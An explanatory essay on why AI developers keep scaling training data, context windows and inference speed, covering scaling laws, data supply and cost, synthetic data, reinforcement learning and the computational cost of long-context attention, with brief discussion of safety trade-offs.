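# Why AI developers keep scaling training data, context length and inference speed despite safety concerns

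## What is being scaled, and the argument for doing it fast

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do programs that write software or search the scientific literature. Over the past decade developers have improved their models largely by scaling, which means keeping the basic method and putting more into it. They train models on more text, let them read more at once, and pay for hardware and software that makes them answer faster. Some of the people who lead this work continue it while warning in public that it could end very badly.

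### Tokens, weights and context windows

Models process text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Because words can be split, the model doesn't need a separate entry for every form of every word in every language. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the usual rule of thumb for English, that one token is about three quarters of a word. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the first Harry Potter book at about 100,000 tokens, for around 75,000 words.

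Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns before anyone uses it. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them. During the main phase of training, the model receives a passage such as "the tenant shall pay the" and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, the conventions of a lease and much else that nobody entered by hand. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that "learning" is a name for this adjustment and does not imply that the model learns as a student does.

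The public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens of high-quality text, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries. That is about as much text as a hundred million Harry Potter books, and developers already train models on nearly that much.

Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and, as Anthropic's *Context windows* points out, the answer. Anthropic's leading Claude models take up to a million tokens, about ten times the length of the first Harry Potter novel. By Epoch AI's measure, the longest windows had grown about thirtyfold a year for several years. Even a million-token window holds only a ten-millionth of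 the text on which a developer might train the model.

Inference speed includes both how long a user waits for the first token and how many tokens per second arrive after that. Both matter most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Each step is another round of inference, and the tools' output takes up more of the context window.

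A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as data, parameters or computation grow. Researchers fit it to the errors of a series of smaller models, then use it to estimate how a larger one should perform. Using ten times the computation in training tends to improve performance by a predictable amount. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but there is no guarantee that it will hold for the next tenfold increase. The formulas also predict technical scores, and a better score may not make a model more commercially valuable.

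### What a model has learned, what it reads, and how fast it answers

These are easy to confuse, as when people say a chatbot "learns" from what they tell it. Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a client may end a supply contract early because the supplier missed two deliveries.

The model learned in training what a contract is, how courts tend to treat a serious breach, and how lawyers write. More of this general knowledge would not reveal the terms of this contract, which is private and never appeared in the training data. If the lawyer forgets to attach it, the model can describe what supply contracts usually provide, or it can make up a plausible clause. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, attributes most incorrect answers to context that is missing, wrong or of poor quality.

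Now the lawyer attaches the contract, say 30,000 words or 40,000 tokens, and two amendments. The model can find that clause 14 requires written notice and gives the supplier thirty days to fix the problem, and that the second amendment changed thirty days to sixty. If the context window had been too small to include the amendments, the answer would have been wrong even if the model understood contract law well.

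Inference speed affects how long the lawyer waits for this answer, but not its text. The wait can be longer than the visible answer suggests, because many current models write out intermediate reasoning first. OpenAI counts and bills those hidden tokens as output. If the model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 600-token answer, that takes 160 seconds at 60 tokens per second and 16 seconds at 600. For one question, the faster speed is a small convenience. For an agent that checks the same clause in 500 contracts, one after another, it cuts the job from 22 hours to a little over two, though the firm could also split the work among several copies of the model.

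A model's weights stay the same during inference, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains, so a conversation leaves them unchanged. Products that seem to remember a user from one week to the next do so without training the model further. The software saves notes and puts them in the context window for the model to read at the start of the next conversation. When a single conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, which Anthropic warns may drop details.

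The division between weights and context is a slight simplification, as *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) acknowledges, although it uses the division too. Some evidence also suggests that the two can interfere with each other. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on ten billion tokens of books and varied only the length of the training window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on questions asked without any supporting text rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. The paper proposes that when nearby text supplies the information needed for a prediction, the model can reduce its error by using that text directly, so it stores less of the information in its weights.

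In a second experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues further trained larger models, of up to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology, each accompanied by eight documents. Models trained with more documents from the right field later did better when given helpful documents, but worse when given misleading ones or none.

How far this carries over to commercial models is uncertain. The models in the first experiment had at most 750 million parameters, and the total amount of text stayed fixed, whereas a developer with enough money could train on more. But the same pattern appears in two published model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, whose long-window versions score lower than their short-window versions. Developers therefore can't assume that they can increase training data or context length without affecting the other.

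### The case for rapid scaling

Developers, investors and officials tend to make the argument in parts. Put together, it has six steps.

1. More training data makes models predictably better.
2. Longer context lets them do work they otherwise could not, such as checking a contract against all of its amendments.
3. Faster inference multiplies the value of both, since the same model gets through more work in a day and people will use it for tasks on which they would not have waited.
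4. The resulting gains in content (text, code, images, video) and in scientific discovery are large.
5. Those who scale can capture enough of the gains to pay for it.
6. The safety costs are smaller than the gains, or one developer's restraint would not reduce them.

The conclusion is that developers should keep scaling, and fast.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts nearly all of this argument. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI systems improve predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as they get more computation and more training tasks. He thinks models may soon absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he hopes for enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. The essay also describes how such systems might turn on people or serve terrorists and dictators. Amodei still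 thinks the odds of overcoming these dangers are good, provided that people act "decisively and carefully". Quartz, the business news site, drew a bleaker conclusion from the essay, that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down.

The conclusion depends on all six steps, and if any of them fails, only a weaker conclusion follows. If longer context added little to most work, there would still be a case for more data and faster answers, but not for the expense of very large context windows. If the gains were large but competition drove prices down until no developer made a profit, scaling could benefit the world while ruining the companies doing it. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved by about as much as the scaling laws predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a sign that technical gains do not necessarily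 bring proportionate economic value.

Scaling fast needs a separate argument from scaling at all, because more data would still make models better, and longer context windows would still make them more useful, if the work took three times as long. Speed makes sense only if delay does some harm, for example if a rival takes the customers or patients wait longer for a treatment that AI would have helped to find.

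The safety risks in the last step include misuse, since people can use capable models for fraud, cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. People could also lose control of AI systems and have no clear way to regain it. The training data can cause harm too, because it can contain private details, copyrighted work, dangerous instructions and images of abuse.

These harms depend partly on how fast AI is developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, and that it leaves institutions less able to build up oversight. If so, the same models could be more dangerous if they arrive sooner, and a comparison of harms and gains has to specify the pace as well as the technology.

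The "or" in the last step also joins two different claims. If the safety harms are smaller than the gains, scaling is worthwhile for society as a whole. The claim about restraint is much weaker. If one developer stopped, a competitor might simply release a similar model some months later. Stopping alone might then achieve nothing, even if scaling left everyone worse off, and it would remain an open question whether all developers should slow down together or whether a government should make them.

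### Who finds it attractive

Scaling may appeal to developers, investors, customers and governments for different reasons. Developers want models that sell, and they also use the models in their own research; Amodei reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code. Investors want a return, which depends on whether developers can capture the gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the hundreds of billions of dollars going into infrastructure a bet on uncertain returns, with consumer trust still low on average and many firms struggling to put AI to use. Customers can be indifferent to investors' returns, and would benefit from a price war that wiped investors out, at least until developers could no longer afford to train new models.

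Customers also differ in how much they benefit from faster inference. A law firm that runs its contract checks overnight benefits little, while a programmer waiting for an agent to finish benefits a lot.

Governments hope scaling will bring economic growth, scientific results and an advantage over rival states. They can't rely on the excuse that one developer's restraint changes nothing, because a government can restrain every developer in its territory at once. A government can still point to developers abroad, but whether that excuse holds depends on what other governments would do and whether they could reach an agreement.

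Many of the people who could be harmed are outside these groups or only barely in them. Someone who sends their savings to a fraudster with a cloned voice may never have bought an AI product or owned a share in a company that makes one. Developers, investors, customers and ministers can all consider a bargain good without taking that person's loss into account.

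## Why more training data is expected to make better models

The case for rapid scaling begins with the claim that more training data makes models predictably better. This claim is based on scaling laws, which let a developer estimate the result of a very large training run before paying for it.

### From data to error

The error that scaling laws predict is called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if the probability was 1/100. A model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text it was not trained on.

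In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls as a power law. Each tenfold increase in data, parameters or computation cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion as the last. They advised developers to spend most of a growing budget on larger models. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

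Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reversed this advice in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger and had been trained with about the same amount of computation on a fifth of the text. They disagreed with Kaplan partly because Kaplan's team had left some parameters out of its count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied Hoffmann's analysis in several ways and found that the advice still held.

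Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss of the finished model.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Some text is simply unpredictable. After "they named the baby", hundreds of continuations are reasonable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this penalty is, and a sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
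- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited data, and B and b work in the same way.

The coefficients they published did not fit their own data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of the dots in a chart, then fitted the formula again. It turned out that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early. The team had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless but inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected version is:

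L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The faulty coefficients implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla, and the team's other two methods also gave about 20. The corrected coefficients give about 20 as well, which resolves the discrepancy.

*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that usually predicts results outside the fitted range with less error than Hoffmann's. On one large set of training runs, it cut the error in predicting the effect of more data by more than half, but it was hardly any better for the runs furthest from the fitted ones. Developers can be fairly sure that the curve will keep falling, but less sure how far.

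### What a small fall in error is worth

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.974. The model's limited size accounts for 0.081 of that, and its limited training data for 0.075. Training on ten times as much text would lower the loss to 1.931, and a hundred times as much would lower it to 1.913. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.5% and 14.8%, respectively.

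Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, objects that error falls far too slowly for the resources required. In Kaplan's fit, loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of computation, so halving it would take about a million times as much computation. Hoffmann's formula gives a smaller increase because it excludes the part of the loss that no model can remove. Halving the rest takes about seven times as many parameters and as much data. Since training computation grows with the product of the two, it rises about fiftyfold, and the next halving requires another fiftyfold increase.

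This arithmetic follows from the scaling laws themselves, so the disagreement is over how much a small fall in average loss matters. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a given token typically stays on a plateau, drops sharply once the model learns the pattern that predicts it, and then settles on a lower plateau. When a run was repeated from a different random start, the same token dropped at about the same point. The drops have similar shapes and differ mainly in their timing, with many tokens dropping early and fewer and fewer later on, and together they add up to the smooth curve of average loss.

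When average loss falls by 0.04, the model may have become slightly better at everything, or it may have learned to predict a few tokens that it used to get badly wrong. If those tokens are the key step in a proof, the improvement matters far more than you would guess from the average. This partly answers Ord. However, Wang and colleagues measured tokens without testing whether the ones learned late matter to users, and some of those are presumably obscure names that few users need.

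Wang and colleagues also used the timings to speed up training. They ranked text samples by how many of their tokens the model was about to learn, then trained it more on the highest-ranked samples and less on the lowest. Loss fell 11% faster. A version that kept adjusting the mixture during training did about as well. Both experiments used a model of only 290 million parameters, and estimating the timings took an earlier training run, so a large developer would have to test whether the speedup holds at its own scale.

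Ord's second worry is that loss can keep falling without the model becoming more useful. A model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would get steadily better at nursery rhymes. Ord thinks something similar happens to models that have already been trained on most of the world's books, because more Reddit comments add little.

Developers seem to share the worry, judging by how much effort they put into selecting data. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, scores documents for quality and gives code, mathematics and science a much larger share than they have on the web, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen3.5 model on considerably more data than its predecessor and filtered that data more strictly. Qwen3.5 also has a more efficient design, and it matched the base version of Qwen3-Max, which has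 more than a trillion parameters. Because the amount of data, the filtering and the design all changed at once, nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much each contributed.

### Why heavy use raises the demand for data

Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But a developer also pays each time someone uses the model, so one with many customers can save money by training a smaller model, which costs less to run, on more data than the rule recommends. This is called overtraining.

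A model with half of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. Halving the parameters raises the part of the loss due to limited size from 0.081 to 0.104. To compensate, the smaller model has to lower the part due to limited data from 0.075 to 0.053, which takes 2.6 times as much text, or 3.65 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model needs 30% more computation to train. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model uses 70 billion operations per token instead of 140 billion. After about 2.5 trillion tokens, the computation saved exceeds the extra used in training.

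| Parameters | Training tokens for a loss of 1.974 | Training operations | Operations per token served | Cheaper overall than the 70-billion model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion | – |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 2.5 trillion tokens served |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 35 billion | 24 trillion tokens served |

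For a popular model, 2.5 trillion tokens is very little usage. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the company was processing more than 6 billion tokens a minute for outside developers. At that rate, all its models together would process 2.5 trillion tokens in seven hours. The more people use a model, the smaller it is worth making it, and each reduction in size requires more training text to maintain the same performance.

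The benefit of shrinking the model eventually runs out, as the last row of the table suggests. Halving the model a second time multiplies the text needed by eight, and below about 11 billion parameters no amount of text would match Chinchilla. These last figures are rough, because Hoffmann's experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens. The results are also sensitive to the coefficients. With Hoffmann's original ones, the 35-billion model would need only 2.6 trillion tokens and would take less compute both to train and to run, so there would be no trade-off.

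In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) built a simple model of an AI developer's revenues and costs. They found that overtraining by a factor of up to 100 could be most profitable, depending on how demand responds to quality. They estimated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was overtrained by a factor of 10.

Developers who release their models' weights publicly often report how much text they trained on. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than twice the 14.8 trillion it used for DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024. MiniMax used 29.2 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports 15.5 trillion, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese research project, reports 10.5 trillion. Most of these are mixture-of-experts models,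 which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. These active parameters largely determine the cost of running the model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | about 670 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | about 2,500 |
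| *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, M2 | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | about 3,000 |
| *Kimi K2* | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | about 480 |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 8B | 8.6 billion | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | about 1,200 |

The Japanese model is the clearest case of overtraining, because it uses all its parameters for every token and has 60 times Hoffmann's ratio of tokens to parameters. The others are harder to judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 21 tokens per parameter if all its parameters are counted, but Hoffmann's formula describes models that use every parameter, so it doesn't show whether to count all of them or only those used for each token. Token counts are also hard to compare between models. *Motif 3* (2026) lets a single token span several words, so its 12.5 trillion tokens hold as much text as 15 trillion or more of other developers' tokens.

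OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom publish how much data they train their models on, but Alibaba has said that it trained Qwen3-Max, whose weights it has not released, on 36 trillion tokens.

### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues, who work with Epoch AI, estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that it is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

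That estimate of 300 trillion tokens is thirty times the ten trillion tokens of high-quality text in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mostly because the two define usable text differently. In 2022 Epoch AI also estimated about ten trillion, assuming that half of all good training text came from curated sources such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, which multiplied the estimate by five. Others showed that models can usefully be trained on the same text several times, which multiplied it by another two to five. Forecasts of when text will run out therefore depend partly on how good filters will become.

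How soon developers run out of text also depends on how much they overtrain. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that they would exhaust the stock by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of five, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. That year has passed, and the largest published training sets are only about an eighth of the stock, though closed laboratories may be using more. DeepSeek slightly more than doubled its training text between V3 and V4, in about a year and a half. At that pace, it would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2030, well inside the forecast range.

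Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more pessimistic at a conference in December 2024, saying that "we have but one internet" and that training on ever more of it would end. Hoffmann's formula gives a rough estimate of the gains that remain. Starting from Chinchilla, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 9 trillion tokens, halving it again takes 62 trillion, and a third halving would take more than 400 trillion, which is more than Villalobos and colleagues think exists.

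When the text runs out, developers could still make their models larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would improve models by as much as another hundredfold increase in computation normally does, before progress levelled off. But it would undo the savings from overtraining, because larger models cost more to run for each token. Villalobos and colleagues also considered private messages, which they thought developers were unlikely to use at scale for legal reasons, and data other than text. Such data can be valuable in its own field, as genomes are for the biology model Evo 2, but no one has shown that most of it helps language models much.

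### Repeated and synthetic text

The easiest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on a dataset up to four times works almost as well as training on the same total amount of new text. After that, each pass helps less, and eventually more passes don't help at all. Villalobos and colleagues already counted repetition in the 300 trillion tokens, so it doesn't add to that total.

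Synthetic data, which AI models write or rewrite, could improve models further. Moonshot AI used a model to rephrase good text in different styles, so that Kimi K2's training data would repeat the same facts in new words. In a trial described in *Kimi K2*, a model trained on ten passes through the original text scored about 24% on a test of factual questions, and one trained on a single pass through ten rephrased versions scored about 29%. Rephrasing can help a model learn existing facts but adds no new ones, and a careless rewrite can introduce errors. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

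The best-known objection is model collapse, in which models get worse when they are trained on other models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Each model produces slightly less of the rare material in its training text, until that material disappears.

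The experiment threw away nearly all the human text at each step, which no developer has any reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original articles in each generation, the decline was much milder. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing that data, and the error stopped growing. They also proved, for a simplified mathematical model, that the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

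Developers who add filtered synthetic text to a stock of human text are much closer to the second experiment, so a dramatic collapse seems unlikely for them. A slower loss is harder to rule out, because new web pages increasingly contain model-written text that nobody can reliably separate from the rest. Models would first start to lose rare facts and unusual styles, which few users would think to test.

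### What bought text costs

Developers can also pay for text they can't get for free. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year licence for AI training at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author.

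At about 100,000 tokens a book, that is five cents a token, so a trillion tokens would cost $50 billion and require ten million books. If a rented chip costs two dollars an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the computation to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one token costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. The licence for that token would cost over 100,000 times as much.

Developers can also end up paying for text they take without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 pirated books, about $3,000 for each. The judge, William Alsup, had earlier ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use under American copyright law, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. If other courts agree with Alsup, a developer can buy a second-hand copy, scan it and owe the author nothing, which cuts the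 price per token several hundredfold. If they don't, the licence fee is a better guide to what the text will cost.

Text written to order costs even more. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training material, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, a specialist who writes 500 words an hour costs about 13 cents a token. Developers can afford to pay specialists to write examples that teach a particular skill and to grade a model's answers, but hardly to write trillions of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far more on computation than on data, and predicted that spending would shift toward data if it became the bottleneck.

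### Learning from tasks instead of text

Reinforcement learning needs much less human writing. The model attempts a task, then a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This method still needs tasks with trustworthy scores, which are scarce.

MiniMax makes training tasks from the history of public software projects. It collects programmers' bug fixes and the tests that show whether each fix works. An agent then builds a working copy of the project from before the fix. The model in training tries to repair the bug, and software checks that the tests that used to fail now pass and that the others still pass. MiniMax creates more tasks by adding bugs to the same projects. It attributes most of M2's practical ability to this later stage of training, for which training on 29.2 trillion tokens of text only laid the foundation. Few other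 professions keep records that are so easy to use this way. Contracts, for example, don't come with tests that software can run.

Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales badly, based on charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. On a mathematics competition, letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more. A likely reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. When it is trained to predict text, it gets a correction at every token, whereas a long attempt at a task may get only one score.

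The gains so far were nevertheless inexpensive, because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning makes up 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total. Once it makes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord believed that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. He calculated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Developers would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which they pay for with every answer, whereas they pay for training only once.

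Critics replied that the charts were weak evidence. The one for Grok 4 had no numbers on it, and the training methods were barely a year old. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, gave the critics some support, based on experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. With a well-chosen method, results early in a training run predicted later ones. But performance followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, and the choice of method affected the ceiling's height. A developer can therefore avoid some waste by choosing a good method, but more computation alone won't lift a model past its ceiling.

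Ord also argued that progress from training on text had stalled, citing the muted reception of GPT-4.5. Critics replied that OpenAI had used only 10 to 15 times more computation for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the one before. They added that GPT-4.5 still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on a test of repairing software. Ord conceded that the loss had probably fallen as predicted but maintained that the practical gain was smaller than before.

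Later models are evidence against a stall, at least among developers who release their weights. DeepSeek doubled its training text, and Kimi (2026) announced K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2 had a year earlier. Kimi also reported about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency, meaning that each unit of computation achieves more. These models don't change Ord's figure for reinforcement learning. Even if efficiency there improved as quickly, it would take fifteen such gains to make up a factor of a million, though faster chips and larger budgets would provide part of that factor.

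## What longer context is expected to add

The second step in the case for rapid scaling is that longer context lets models do work they otherwise could not. The largest context windows in 2023 could already hold a contract and its amendments. Developers now have much bigger jobs in mind, with inputs of millions of tokens.

### The expected gains

When a programmer changes one function in a large codebase, code in any other file may depend on it, and a model that reads only some of the files can't detect dependencies in the others. In July 2026 the startup Refiant launched the Protea models, the largest of which has a context window of ten million tokens. According to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026), customers could load all of a company's code at once, or years of clinical trial data that they used to split up.

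In October, Mirendil, a startup that makes tools for AI researchers, announced Fern 0.1, a model with an equally large window. Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that ten million tokens is nearly 500,000 lines of code. A window of that size could also hold the complete records of dozens of agent runs.

Agents fill their context windows quickly, and the software then has to summarise or delete part of their history. An agent that kept its full history could see on Thursday why it rejected a fix on Monday. Mirendil (2026) says Fern's window can hold days of an agent's work.

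A more ambitious hope is that models could learn on the job. Using a model doesn't change its weights, but the model can still pick up a task from examples and corrections in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. With a large enough context window, this might replace some retraining. For example, a new accountant learns over several months which clients pay late and which reports the boss reads. Developers wouldn't retrain a model for each office, but the software could keep months of the office's work in the model's context.

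How much context this would take depends on what the software records. Epoch AI considered an agent that records its screen at two images a second, with each image taking 250 tokens. At that rate, one million tokens would cover about half an hour, ten million about six hours, and ten billion about eight months of continuous recording, or nearly 700 eight-hour working days.

Text takes up far less room. Epoch AI estimated that a person's reading and thinking at work come to roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. Much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words, and Epoch AI accepts that a written summary loses some of it. A model might make up for this by using idle time to reorganise what it has recorded, or developers might find a denser way than text to store it. Either way, an employer would have to record much more of its work than most do now.

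Epoch AI also expects long context to help with reinforcement learning. With a larger window, a model can practise on longer tasks. Some tasks, such as choosing a direction for a research project, take months to show any sign of success. Most attempts at such a task will fail, so the developer has to run many to get even one success the model can learn from. Another model then needs a long context to read and score the attempts.

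This makes long context useful for such training, but not efficient. If a month-long attempt still receives a single score, the model learns even less per token than from the shorter attempts that Ord criticised. Epoch AI suggests adding scores for intermediate steps, which would help, though researchers would still wait weeks for each experiment's result.

### What a long input costs

To predict the next token, a model uses a mechanism called attention to work out which earlier tokens matter. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the values. When the model is about to state the notice period in the lawyer's contract, most of the weight should go to "sixty days"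 in the second amendment.

Attention that makes all these comparisons is called dense. An input of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, so an input ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to length, so few people notice attention's quadratic growth on short inputs.

A model might have 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads that make separate comparisons using queries and keys of 128 numbers. Each token then takes 140 billion operations for the parameters, plus about 2.6 million for attention to every earlier token. After about 53,000 tokens, attention takes more computation than the parameters.

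| Input length | Operations for the parameters | Operations for attention | Time on one chip | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1 minute | 33 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 hour | 330 GB |
| 10 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4 days | 3.3 TB |

The times assume a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Developers spread the work over many chips, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. At $2 per chip-hour, reading a million tokens costs about $2, and reading ten million costs about $180.

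The last column shows the memory needed for the KV cache, where the model stores keys and values so it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. Developers usually save space by letting several heads share keys and values, and in this example 8 sets serve all 64 heads. For each token, the cache holds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 numbers, or 163,840. At 2 bytes a number, that is about 0.33 MB per token and 330 GB for a million tokens. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so one user's cache would fill more than four of them, not counting the model itself. A long context also slows the output, because the hardware has to read the whole cache for each token of the answer.

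The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a similar calculation by Magic, a startup that had just trained a model with a 100-million-token window. With a window that size, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 would need 638 H100s per user for the cache alone.

On these figures, learning on the job looks hopeless for a model with dense attention. A year of one worker's text would need an 11 TB cache, enough to fill the memory of over 140 H100s. The cache for ten billion tokens of screen recording would fill about 41,000.

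### Reading less of the input

Most attention weights are close to zero, so a model could skip most of the comparisons if it could identify them in advance. Methods that do this are called sparse attention. Choosing which tokens to compare is the hard part. A selector that checks every earlier token still does work that grows with the square of the context length, even if each check takes much less computation than full attention.

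*DeepSeek-V4* uses two kinds of layer to reduce computation and memory. One kind merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and applies attention only to the merged entries it scores as most relevant. The other merges many more tokens into each entry and applies attention to all the entries. With a million tokens of context, the Pro model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, and V3.2 already used sparse attention. The Pro model's cache is about 2% of the size of a conventional one with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At that ratio, the 330 GB in the example would shrink to less than 7 GB, and the cache for a year of a worker's text would fit on three H100s.

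*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) further reduces the memory and computation needed for long inputs. Its layers share parts of the cache, and it stores most cached numbers in half a byte each. Most of the input also skips the full computation in the last 20 of the model's 40 layers. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 attention layers use linear attention, according to the newsletter erogol. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a cache that grows with the input.

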